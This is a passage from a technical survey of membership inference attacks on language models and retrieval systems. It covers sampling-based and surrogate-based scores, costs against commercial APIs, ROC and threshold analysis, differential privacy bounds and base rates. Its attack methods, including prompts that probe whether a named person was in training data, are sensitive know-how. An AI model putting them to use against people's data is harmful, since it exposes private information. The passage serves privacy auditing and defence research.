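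Part of PETAL's score measures how difficult the text is for the surrogate, GPT-2 XL, so some of its success may have nothing to do with the target model. In He and colleagues' algorithm, the attacker fits a new line for each text, and a least-squares line passes through the average of its points. The estimated loss is therefore the surrogate's own loss on the text, minus β times the difference between the target's average similarity and the surrogate's. In the example, the target's average similarity is 0.7. If the surrogate's was 0.5, its own loss was 3.0, and the estimate for the target is 3.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 2.0. If the target had generated the same tokens as the surrogate, PETAL would have returned the surrogate's loss of 3.0.

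This seems to matter on WikiMIA, whose members and non-members come from different years. In another result from He and colleagues, the AUC for Pythia-6.9B fell from 0.64 to 0.50 when they scored texts by the difference between GPT-2 XL's perplexity and the target's. Much of what perplexity detects on this benchmark therefore seems to be a difference in difficulty that also affects an older model's perplexity.

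PETAL is cheap enough to use on commercial services. A text of n tokens takes n − 1 queries. When He and colleagues queried only the second half of each text, the AUC on WikiMIA fell from 0.64 to 0.61. They calculated that an attack with this kind of reduced budget would cost $0.003 for a 128-token text on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. They also tested two closed models on a newer set of Wikipedia pages, split by date at March 2024. They had to assume that the older pages were members because neither developer discloses its training data. The AUC was 0.67 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 for Gemini-1.5-Flash, with TPRs of 4.2% and 2.5% at an FPR of 1%.

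He and colleagues also argue that PETAL defeats MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the probabilities a model outputs. MemGuard leaves the most likely label unchanged so that the model stays useful, and PETAL needs only the most likely token.

### Scores from repeated sampling

A model that generates text with some randomness gives different answers to the same prompt, and an attacker can use the spread of answers to estimate probabilities without a surrogate. Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, did this with SaMIA. The attacker cuts the text in two, has the model continue the first part M times, and averages the overlap with the real second part:

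SaMIA(x) = average over M continuations of ROUGE-N(continuation, real ending)

ROUGE-N, a measure from research on automatic summaries, is the fraction of the reference text's runs of N words that also occur in the generated text. Suppose the prompt is "The ferry", the reference text is "sank at noon", and four samples come back as "sank at noon", "sank at midnight", "left at noon" and "was late again". Counting single words, the overlaps are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and the score is their average, 0.58.

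Kaneko and colleagues reported that SaMIA performed on a par with probability-based scores on WikiMIA, and better on long texts. Yi and Li's later tests were less favourable, with average AUCs of 0.575, 0.641 and 0.656 on WikiMIA texts of 32, 64 and 128 words, and between 0.54 and 0.56 on MIMIR. They group SaMIA with CDD, a method that Dong and colleagues published in 2024 for detecting leaked benchmark questions. They think such methods are weakened because long continuations drift away from the original text and exact word matching misses near-synonyms.

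Averaging may also be a weakness, because one continuation in fifty that reproduces a text word for word is strong evidence of training on it but hardly changes the average. *Leak It* (2026) finds that statistics based on extreme values improve on SaMIA's average over the samples. It also reports that average-based membership inference fails a "blind-baseline" control, meaning a comparison with guesses made without the model, while extraction still works for a small number of documents.

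Yi and Li's own attack, SimMIA, samples only the next word after each opening of the text. With few samples, counting exact matches gives a poor estimate. If the target gives "ferry" a probability of 0.04, ten samples will contain no "ferry" about two times in three. If the probability is 0.01, as before training in the earlier example, they will contain none about nine times in ten. SimMIA therefore gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. It then repeats the whole procedure with several known non-members placed in front of the text, and compares the two results:

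SimMIA(x) = −average over words of (similarity with the non-members in front / similarity without them)

The comparison relies on the observation that putting irrelevant text before a passage disturbs a model's predictions more for members than for non-members. The attack needs both this comparison and word-by-word sampling. Against Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA, the full attack had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.75. The AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57 without the comparison, and between 0.48 and 0.56 when the attack sampled whole continuations instead of single words.

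In WPMIA, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, make the score more like a real log-likelihood. They convert the partial credit for each word into an estimated log-probability and average over the text before making any comparison. They also place known members in front of the text, as well as known non-members:

WPMIA(x) = (LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL with nothing in front

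Without any added text, the estimated average log-probability (LL) had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62 against Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA. Adding seven texts known to be members and seven known not to be raised the AUC to about 0.85, so most of the gain comes from information that the attacker supplies. When Niu and colleagues swapped the labels of three texts from each group, the AUC fell to 0.49. It was 0.57 with correctly labelled examples from GitHub and 0.75 with synthetic examples. An attacker who knows nothing certain about the training data should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

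Both groups also tested three commercial models on WikiMIA-25, which Yi and Li built from Wikipedia events of 2015–2016 (members) and March–September 2025 (non-members). They started from 120 members and 120 non-members, and took ten samples per word to limit the cost. The table gives the AUCs.

| Target model | SaMIA | PETAL | SimMIA, January 2026 | SimMIA, rerun in September 2026 | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
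| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.626 | no result | 0.867 | 0.605 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.910 |

PETAL has no result for Claude. Yi and Li point out that it needs the target's tokenization, which many services do not reveal. The difference between the two SimMIA columns is harder to explain. When Niu and colleagues reran the attack with its published settings, the AUC for Claude 4.5 Haiku dropped from 0.867 to 0.605. The cause may be the choice of non-members placed in front, because Yi and Li found that results varied more when they drew these at random. The drop of 0.26 is larger than most of the differences between methods, so the table is weak evidence for any ranking of them.

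### Asking about people instead of texts

A model may learn about a person from dozens of web pages without retaining the wording of any of them. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) therefore test whether information about a particular person or organisation was in the training data. Their attacker has a name and a few clues, such as an employer or a relative, and puts them into prompts modelled on techniques for interviewing witnesses and suspects. In one of these techniques, the interviewer implies that they already know a lot and leaves gaps for the other person to fill. The attacker then measures how similar the answers are to one another in meaning, and a classifier uses these similarities to predict whether the information was in the training data.

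For people, the AUC reached 0.97, and accuracy on a balanced set was 6.0 to 17.5 percentage points higher than that of the best existing label-only method, which Zhu and Yang had adapted to the task. All methods did worse on organisations. A positive result is less informative than it is for a text, because it cannot identify the document that the model trained on. The theory behind the method also assumes that a model never produces a fact about someone that was absent from its training data. Real models can guess correctly, for example by inferring a nationality from a surname, and these guesses look like knowledge from training.

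### Counting answers

Some attacks compute the score by counting successes. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), the attacker uses a small model to find the words in a passage that are hardest to guess from context, hides them one at a time, and asks the target to fill each gap. The score is the number of words the target restores correctly. Ravichander and colleagues call a passage memorised if the score is at least two, so that one lucky guess is not enough.

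They tested this on passages from novels, about half of which came from books published after the models' training data ended. When the hidden words were characters' names, 82% of the passages they labelled as memorised by GPT-4 came from the older books, and the method found 75% of all the passages from those books. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 83% and 47%. When they instead had GPT-4 continue each passage and measured the overlap with the original, the figures were only 57% and 64%.

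Counting is also common in attacks on retrieval systems, which look up documents in a database when a user asks a question and give them to a language model together with the question. A "member" here is a document in the database, regardless of the model's training data. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one such attack, MEntA. The attacker asks five detailed questions about a document and uses a separate model to check whether each answer contains a sentence that follows logically from the document. An answer with such a sentence counts +1 and an "I don't know" counts −1. The score is the average over the questions.

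In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from a collection of scientific papers, with Phi-4 writing the answers, MEntA reached an AUC of 0.991 and found 90.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. When Nguyen and colleagues turned off retrieval in tests with another model, the AUC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.52, so the signal comes from the database.

### Ties and coarse scores

A score made by counting has few possible values, so an attacker can choose among only a few false positive rates. Suppose an attacker asks a model ten yes-or-no questions about details of a text, such as whether the ferry sank at noon, and counts the "yes" answers. The chance of "yes" on each question is 0.6 for a member and 0.3 for a non-member, and the answers are independent. Nguyen and colleagues use this kind of probability model to show that the total count is the best possible score in this situation. Each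 additional "yes" multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same factor, here (0.6/0.3) × (0.7/0.4) = 3.5, so ranking texts by the count is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio.

There are only eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10. The upper part of the range gives these error rates:

| Answer "member" if the count is at least | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 63.3% |
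| 7 | 1.06% | 38.2% |
| 8 | 0.16% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.6% |

For an attacker who can accept an FPR of at most 1%, a threshold of seven slightly exceeds the limit, and a threshold of eight loses more than half of the members that seven would find. No threshold lies between the two, because every text with a count of seven gets the same label. The attacker could reach exactly 1% by labeling a random 93% or so of the texts with a count of seven as members. This would give a TPR of 36.8%, but a publisher could hardly accuse a developer on the basis of a random choice. A ROC curve drawn with straight lines between its points implicitly assumes this randomization.

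Ties are most harmful at the top of the scale. Suppose 3% of the non-members concern famous events, and the model answers "yes" to all ten questions about them from general knowledge. Even the strictest threshold, ten out of ten, then has an FPR of 3%. The attack can stay below 1% only by never answering "member", which gives a TPR of zero, although the AUC is still 0.89.

Nguyen and colleagues compared MEntA with the Interrogation Attack, an earlier method that asks questions to be answered with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". With five questions per document, the Interrogation Attack had a TPR of zero at an FPR of 1% in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, although its AUC was as high as 0.930. In the twelfth, its TPR was 10.4% at FPRs of both 1% and 5%. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain these results, but ties among the highest-scoring documents would produce this pattern.

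Asking more questions gives the score more possible values but takes more computation per text. An attacker can also break ties with a second, finer score, or replace the yes-or-no answers with graded ones. PETAL rarely produces ties because it averages similarities that can take almost any value within their range.

A coarse score can still work well if few non-members reach its highest values. With five questions, MEntA's score has only eleven possible values. Non-members mostly get negative scores because the system usually answers "I don't know" when the document is missing, so almost all of the highest scores belong to members.

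## What a threshold does to false positives and false negatives

If an attack's score can take almost any value, the attacker can set the threshold almost anywhere, and each position gives a different pair of false positive and false negative rates. Suppose non-members' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and members' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.7. The two distributions overlap so much that a threshold at 0.7 misses half of all members and wrongly labels 24% of non-members as members.

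These distributions give an AUC of 0.69, about the same as strong attacks on language models. Hayes and colleagues got 0.689 with the likelihood-ratio attack LiRA on a 302-million-parameter model trained for one epoch. A simple shift in the average is also a fair approximation for language models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) compared the losses of members and non-members in five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Both sets of losses were close to symmetric and differed mainly in their average.

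### The ROC curve, point by point

The FPR at a threshold t is the area under the non-member curve to the right of t, and the TPR is the area under the member curve to the right of t:

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 0.7)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The last column of the table assumes equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | False negative rate | Share of all answers that are correct |
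|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 95.5% | 4.5% | 55.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% | 62.9% |
| 0.35 | 36.3% | 63.7% | 36.3% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 38.2% | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 17.2% | 82.8% | 56.1% |
| 2.326 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 94.8% | 52.1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 50.4% |

Each row is one point on the ROC curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the attack labels nothing a member, and ends at the top right, where it labels everything a member.

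Moving the threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Raising it from 0.35 to 2.326 cuts the false positives among 1,000 non-members from 363 to 10, but increases the false negatives among 1,000 members from 363 to 948. Reducing both requires a better score or more evidence about the same text.

The threshold of 0.35 gives the most correct answers. The two bell curves cross there, so a score of 0.35 is equally likely for a member and a non-member. An attacker who always gives the likelier answer is using this threshold. Yeom and colleagues describe such an attacker, who knows how a model's errors are distributed on training data and on new data. The threshold suits someone who considers both errors equally bad and expects as many members as non-members. An author preparing to accuse a developer would want a much higher threshold, which would miss most of the texts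 the model was trained on.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, the 1933 theorem on which LiRA rests, also gives the best way to use any single score. For each score s, the likelihood ratio is

LR(s) = probability density of s among members / probability density of s among non-members

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the highest TPR at a given FPR is to answer "member" when LR(s) is at least c, with c set to give that FPR.

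Suppose an attacker wants to find as many members as possible without exceeding a given FPR. Labeling a small range of scores "member" raises both the FPR and the true positive rate (TPR), because the range contains some non-members and some members. The likelihood ratio is the increase in TPR divided by the increase in FPR, so the attacker should include the ranges with the highest ratios first and stop when the FPR reaches the limit. Any other rule leaves out a range with a higher ratio and includes one with a lower ratio, and swapping the two would find more members at the same FPR.

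In the example, LR(s) = exp(0.7s − 0.245). It is 1 at a score of 0.35, 2.5 at 1.645, 4.0 at 2.326 and 6.8 at 3.09. These values are the slopes of the ROC curve at the corresponding points. Because LR rises with the score, an attacker with an FPR limit of 1% does best to accept every score above 2.326, which finds 5.2% of members. Accepting only scores between 1.000 and 1.042 would also give an FPR of 1% but would find 1.6% of members.

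A threshold on the score is optimal only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. The ratio did not always do so for the image classifier that Carlini and colleagues attacked. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, so the likelihood ratio was slightly below 1 at the highest scores. An attacker who could tolerate few false positives would have done better not to label those images as members.

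Jawad and colleagues apply the lemma to HT-MIA, whose score is the share of a text's hardest tokens that became more probable in fine-tuning. They show that a threshold is the best rule for this score if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. That condition would hold exactly if the tokens were independent, but tokens in a real text are not, so this is an approximation. They also point out that the threshold is best only among rules based on this score, and that an attacker who computes a different score from the same probabilities may do better.

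Jawad and colleagues also derive how many tokens would guarantee low error rates, again assuming independence. Suppose the share of hard tokens that become more probable is 0.4 higher for members than for non-members, and the threshold is halfway between the two. Then 38 tokens are enough to keep both error rates at or below 5%. If the difference is 0.2, the same guarantee requires 150 tokens. HT-MIA uses 20 to 30 tokens per text, so the guarantee does not cover the attack as they ran it.

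### What a score keeps and a hard label loses

An attacker who records scores can draw the whole ROC curve, rank the texts from most to least suspicious, and change the threshold later. Hard labels, the attack's yes-or-no answers, give only one point on the curve. At a threshold of 2.326, scores of 2.4 and 4.5 both get the label "member", although the first is 4 times as likely for a member as for a non-member and the second is 18 times as likely. A score of 2.3 gets the label "non-member", although it is almost as strong evidence of membership as 2.4.

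Borderline texts are common. Hayes and colleagues estimated how often LiRA would correctly label each member of a training set if they retrained the target model with different random seeds. For many texts the estimate was close to half the time, so their labels could easily change from one training run to the next.

The loss of information grows when the attacker combines evidence. Suppose a book's 16 chapters were either all in the training data or all left out, and the attacker has a score for each chapter from the distributions above. For simplicity, assume the scores are independent, although scores for chapters by one author would not quite be.

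| What the attacker has for each chapter | Rule for calling the book a member | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Average score of at least 0.596 | 0.85% | 66% |
| A hard label, with a threshold of 0.35 | At least 11 of 16 chapters labelled "member" | 0.85% | 45% |
| A hard label, with a threshold of 2.326 | At least 2 of 16 chapters labelled "member" | 1.1% | 20% |

An attack on a single chapter at an FPR of 1% would identify 5.2% of members, so counting hard labels across chapters is a large improvement. Scores do much better than hard labels because a chapter that scores 3 counts for more than one that scores 0.4. Strict labels do worst here because they mark nearly all chapters as non-members, which discards most of the chapters' combined evidence.

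Hard labels still have uses beyond giving a publisher the yes or no needed for a decision. If the attacker fixes the threshold before looking at the scores, nobody can suspect them of moving it to get the answer they wanted. Hard labels are also enough to measure one FPR and one TPR, and a single such pair can disprove a developer's claim about privacy.

### The gap attack: one operating point

Some attacks have no threshold to move. One of them is Yeom and colleagues' attack on a classifier, which answers "member" whenever the classifier is right about the record. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) named it the gap attack because its accuracy depends on the gap between the classifier's accuracy on its training data and on new data:

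accuracy of the attack = 1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

The attack labels an example a member whenever the classifier classifies it correctly, so the TPR is the classifier's accuracy on its training data and the FPR is its accuracy on new data. A good classifier therefore gives the attack a very high FPR.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) reports the accuracies of several image classifiers, and the gap attack's performance can be calculated directly from them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

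| Classifier trained on | Gap attack's TPR | Gap attack's FPR | Gap attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.94% | 93.63% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.75% | 69.30% | 63.7% |

The gap attack has the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 as the threshold of 0.35 in the example with two normal distributions. In that example, however, the attacker could lower the FPR from 36% to 5% or 1% by raising the threshold. The gap attacker can lower it only by labeling a random subset of the correctly classified images as members. At an FPR of 1%, this finds 1.4% of the members of CIFAR-100 and 1.07% of those of CIFAR-10, which is hardly better than guessing.

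The gap attack's "non-member" answers are much more informative than its "member" answers. The CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong about 6.37% of new images and only 0.06% of its training images, so a mistake is about 100 times as likely on a non-member as on a member. But the classifier makes few mistakes, and attackers seldom want evidence that it did not train on a photograph.

The gap attack is now used mainly as a baseline, as in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025). An attacker who sees only the predicted class needs additional queries to outperform it.

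### How AUC and accuracy can mislead

In the example with two normal distributions, the AUC is 0.69, of which 0.45 comes from thresholds with an FPR above 50% and less than a thousandth comes from thresholds with an FPR below 1%. Two attacks can therefore have similar AUCs but perform very differently at the low FPRs that matter.

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first determines membership perfectly for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

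Jebreel and colleagues found a similar reversal in real attacks on CIFAR-10. They compared LiRA, for which they trained 256 reference models, with an attack that applies one threshold to the target model's scores for all images. The last column shows the TPR that two normal distributions of equal width would have at the same AUC as the attack.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR expected from two normal distributions |
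|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, online | 0.765 | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| LiRA, offline | 0.556 | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One threshold for all images | 0.600 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The single threshold has a higher AUC than offline LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, offline LiRA finds more than 30 times as many members as the single threshold, which does no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the single threshold had a slightly higher AUC (0.699) than in the worked example, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was only 0.1%, compared with 0.8% in the example.

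Dodd and colleagues explain why a threshold on the loss behaves this way for image classifiers. Most images have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them. The difference lies in a long tail of high losses, which come mostly from non-members. Training moves difficult images from this tail into the low-loss group, where the loss alone can't distinguish them from easy non-members. The attack can therefore identify many non-members with confidence, which raises the AUC, but not members. LiRA can identify the difficult members because its reference models show that their loss would have been high without training on them.

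A second pair of normal distributions has the same property. Yeom and colleagues consider models that predict a number, with errors centred on zero and larger on new data than on training data. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 1 for members and 2 for non-members, and an error closer to zero gives a higher score. The AUC is 0.705, slightly better than the 0.69 for the shifted distributions. But even an error of exactly zero is only twice as likely for a member as for a non-member, so at an FPR of 1% the TPR is at most 2.0%, compared with 5.2% for the shifted distributions.

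AUC is a better guide for language models, though an imperfect one. Dodd and colleagues found that the AUC of a plain loss attack predicted LiRA's TPR on the five GPT-2 models with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. That error is modest in absolute terms, but it is larger than the entire TPR of 0.8% in the worked example at an FPR of 0.1%. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for a second epoch on the same texts, LiRA's AUC rose but its TPR at the lowest FPRs fell. They saw a similar pattern in a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs.

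The TPR at a very low FPR is harder to measure reliably because it depends on a handful of non-members. Jawad and colleagues use a Wikipedia test set with 5,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows only five false positives, and one or two unusual texts can change the TPR considerably. They warn against reading much into small differences between methods at that level.

### The same score at nine thresholds

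Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the threshold as well as the score. Jawad and colleagues measured HT-MIA's accuracy at nine thresholds on Qwen-3-0.6B models fine-tuned on clinical notes or Wikipedia articles. Half of the texts in each test were members.

| Threshold | Accuracy on clinical notes | Accuracy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 51.4% | 51.1% |
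| 0.3 | 56.2% | 58.3% |
| 0.4 | 66.1% | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 76.8% | 83.8% |
| 0.6 | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 76.4% | 74.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.3% | 60.9% |
| 0.9 | 53.8% | 51.6% |

The AUC is 0.884 for the clinical notes and 0.910 for Wikipedia in every row. At a threshold of 0.6, HT-MIA looks like a strong attack on the clinical notes, and at 0.9 it looks barely better than guessing. The score is a share of 20 to 30 tokens, so these thresholds differ by only six to nine tokens.

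In the table, accuracy is low at a threshold of 0.1 because the attack labels almost every text a member, and at 0.9 because it labels very few texts members. The errors at high thresholds are mostly missed members, which an attacker who wants to avoid false accusations may accept. At an FPR of 1%, HT-MIA found 38.4% of the members among the clinical notes, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68.7% and so to a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8. For Wikipedia, it found 50.0% of the members at a threshold of about 0.7. The most accurate thresholds, 0.6 for the notes and 0.5 for Wikipedia, would have produced many more false positives.

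### The limit that differential privacy sets

A developer can limit how well any attack works, at every threshold, by training with differential privacy. In the usual method, the developer caps the influence of each training example on each update of the model and then adds random noise. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. It compares two training sets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible trained models,

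probability that the model is in S, if the record was included ≤ e^ε × (probability that the model is in S, if it was not) + δ

The limit on attacks follows almost at once. An attacker who tests a particular text will answer "member" for some models and "non-member" for others. Let S be the set of models for which the answer is "member". The probability on the left is then the TPR, and the one on the right is the FPR:

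TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The inequality holds for every score and every threshold, because any attack amounts to a choice of S. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, note that it applies even to an attacker who knows every other record in the training data. The same argument with the two training sets exchanged gives a second limit, which matters at higher FPRs:

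TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

For ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, e^ε is about 7.4. The table compares the limit with the rates from the worked example.

| FPR | Highest TPR that the guarantee allows | TPR in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 36.3% | 91.4% | 63.7% |
| 5% | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.84% |

The guarantee allows the first three points but not the last, so no attack could achieve all the error rates in the worked example against a model with this guarantee. The attack's AUC of 0.69 and accuracy of 63.7% do not show this conflict.

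Kulynych and colleagues report that developers usually choose an ε between 2 and 10. At ε = 10 the limit is almost meaningless, since e^10 is about 22,000 and the guarantee allows a TPR above 99.99% at an FPR of 0.1%. Yeom and colleagues proved an older, weaker limit, that the TPR minus the FPR is at most e^ε − 1. When ε is above 0.69, this limit exceeds 1 and rules out nothing.

Kulynych and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of noise directly from the TPR that a developer will tolerate at a low FPR. In their tests, this gave the same protection as the usual method of choosing it from ε, with as little as half the noise, and raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy on a text classification task by as much as 18 percentage points. They also found that choosing the noise to limit the average advantage, the TPR minus the FPR, can make attacks stronger at low FPRs.

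The guarantee is an upper limit, and real attacks may do much worse than it allows. Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-0.6B on the clinical notes with ε = 100, a value at which the formula rules out practically nothing. HT-MIA's AUC still fell from 0.884 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing. A stronger attack might succeed, so this result does not show that such a model is private.

The inequality can also be used to test a developer's privacy claim. Online LiRA's TPR of 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 is possible only if e^ε is at least about 100, which means ε is at least about 4.6. The classifier that Jebreel and colleagues attacked had no privacy guarantee, but if its developer had claimed an ε of 2, this one point on the ROC curve would have been strong evidence against the claim, subject to sampling error in the two rates.

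## Reading a score as a probability of membership

An attack with an FPR of 1% mislabels 1% of non-members, but this does not mean that 99% of its "member" answers are correct. Testers measure the FPR and the TPR on texts whose membership they already know. A publisher who has a book's score and wants the probability that the book was in the training data also needs the base rate, which is the share of members among the texts under test.

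### Numbers that look like probabilities

The table gives five kinds of number for the ferry sentence after training, using the invented distributions from the LiRA example. The attack classifier's output is also invented.

| Number | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score (loss, sign reversed) | −1.61 | Average log-probability per token |
| p-value | 0.04 | Share of models not trained on the sentence that would give it a loss this low |
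| Likelihood ratio | 4.3 | How many times more probable this loss is for a member than for a non-member |
| Attack classifier's output | 0.90 | A number that the classifier learned to make high for members and low for non-members |
| Posterior probability | 81% at a base rate of 50%, 4.2% at a base rate of 1% | The chance that the sentence is a member, given its loss |

To compute a p-value, the attacker assumes that the text is a non-member and works out how often such a text would score at least this well. The p-value therefore cannot also be the probability that the text is a non-member, and subtracting a p-value of 0.04 from 1 does not give a 96% chance of membership.

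The output of an attack classifier, like the one Shokri and colleagues trained on shadow models, is just as easy to misread as a probability of membership. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, ran that attack on a model trained on Texas hospital records, with equal numbers of members and non-members. Of the records with an output of at least 0.91, 88.9% were members, compared with only 72.6% of those with an output of at least 0.99, though the latter figure varied considerably between training runs.

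### Bayes' rule

Suppose a share π of the tested texts are members, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the probability densities of the score s among members and non-members. Members with a score near s then make up a part of the pool proportional to π × f₁(s), and non-members a part proportional to (1 − π) × f₀(s). The probability that a text with this score is a member is the members' share of the total:

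P(member | s) = π f₁(s) / [π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)]

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus itself. Dividing the expression by the matching one for non-members cancels the total, and leaves

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

where the prior odds are π/(1 − π). For the ferry sentence, a base rate of 50% means prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds are 4.3 and the probability is 81%. A base rate of 1% means prior odds of 1/99. The posterior odds are then 0.043, and the probability is 4.2%.

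Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the same rule for the whole trained model, averaging over the attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the training data. Their attacker compares the model's loss on a text with the typical loss on that text under models that did not train on it. If the two are equal, the posterior probability of membership equals the base rate, so the attacker has learned nothing.

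The rule also shows how far differential privacy protects a single text. With δ = 0, the guarantee limits the likelihood ratio to e^ε. For ε = 2, an attacker who starts from a base rate of 1% cannot reach a probability above 6.9%, but one who starts from 50% can reach 88%. Sablayrolles and colleagues give a simpler limit, the base rate plus ε/4, which is useful only when ε is small.

### Positive predictive value

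The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of "member" answers that are correct:

PPV = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

In the example with two normal distributions, the attack finds 5.2% of members at an FPR of 1%. The table applies these rates to three pools of 100,000 texts.

| Base rate | Members labelled "member" | Non-members labelled "member" | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,600 | 500 | 84% |
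| 10% | 520 | 900 | 37% |
| 1% | 52 | 990 | 5% |

Every row uses the same attack and threshold. A stricter threshold does not help much at the lowest base rate. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack finds 0.84% of members, and the PPV at a base rate of 1% is still only 7.8%.

The PPV is an average over all the texts above the threshold, so a particular text's chance of being a member may be far from it. At a base rate of 10%, a text exactly at the threshold has a 31% chance of being a member, and a text with a score of 4.5 has a 67% chance.

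Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members, a PPV of 71%. Half of the pool were members, so the likelihood ratio for this group is 713/287, or about 2.5. If only 1% of the pool had been members and the scores had behaved in the same way, about 2.4% of the texts above the same cut-off would have been members.

This cut-off was strict: the pool held about 14 million texts, so 287 false positives correspond to an FPR of about 0.004%. If member and non-member scores had followed normal distributions of equal width with the same AUC, the PPV for the top 1,000 would have been about 94%. The highest LiRA scores were therefore much weaker evidence of membership than one would expect from the AUC. This is probably because LiRA fits each of its normal distributions to about 64 models, and such fits are least reliable in the tails, where extreme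 scores arise.

### Jayaraman and colleagues on balanced tests

Most published tests have a base rate of 50% because they follow the game of Yeom and colleagues, which picks a member or a non-member by a fair coin flip. Jayaraman and colleagues replaced the fair coin with one that picks a member with probability p. They argue that p is far below one half in most situations where exposure as a member could harm someone. In an epidemic, for example, the training set might contain the patients admitted to one hospital, and the non-members would be everyone else in the city.

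An attack can have a high membership advantage (the TPR minus the FPR) even when many of the examples it flags as members are non-members. A differential privacy guarantee with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001 allows an advantage of 0.98 at an FPR of 1%. With 100 non-members for every member, an attack with that advantage and FPR has a PPV of only about 0.5, so about half of the examples it flags are non-members.

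To test the effect on real attacks, Jayaraman and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 records and varied the number of non-members in the test. The table gives the highest PPV that each attack reached on customer purchase records.

| Attack | 1 non-member per member | 2 per member | 10 per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 73.0% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack classifier | 73.4% | 62.3% | 33.1% |
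| Merlin | 93.4% | 84.0% | 69.7% |
| Morgan | 98.0% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 9% |

Bayes' rule predicts the first row almost exactly. A PPV of 73.0% means 2.7 correct member predictions for each wrong one. With ten times as many non-members, that ratio falls to 0.27, which gives a PPV of 21.3%. The PPV of the other attacks fell less, partly because Jayaraman and colleagues searched for the best threshold again at each ratio of non-members to members.

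The Merlin attack adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises, which should happen more often for a record that the model has fitted closely. The Morgan attack also requires the loss to lie between two limits. The lower limit excludes records so easy that their loss is close to zero whether or not the model was trained on them. Morgan's positive predictive value is impressive, but it applies to very few records. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its advantage was 0.1%, which means it identified roughly ten of the 10,000 members.

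Balanced test sets are still useful. The TPR, FPR and AUC do not depend on the base rate, and a test with equal numbers of members and non-members measures both error rates efficiently. But it is a mistake to apply the accuracy or PPV from such a test to a pool with a different base rate.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

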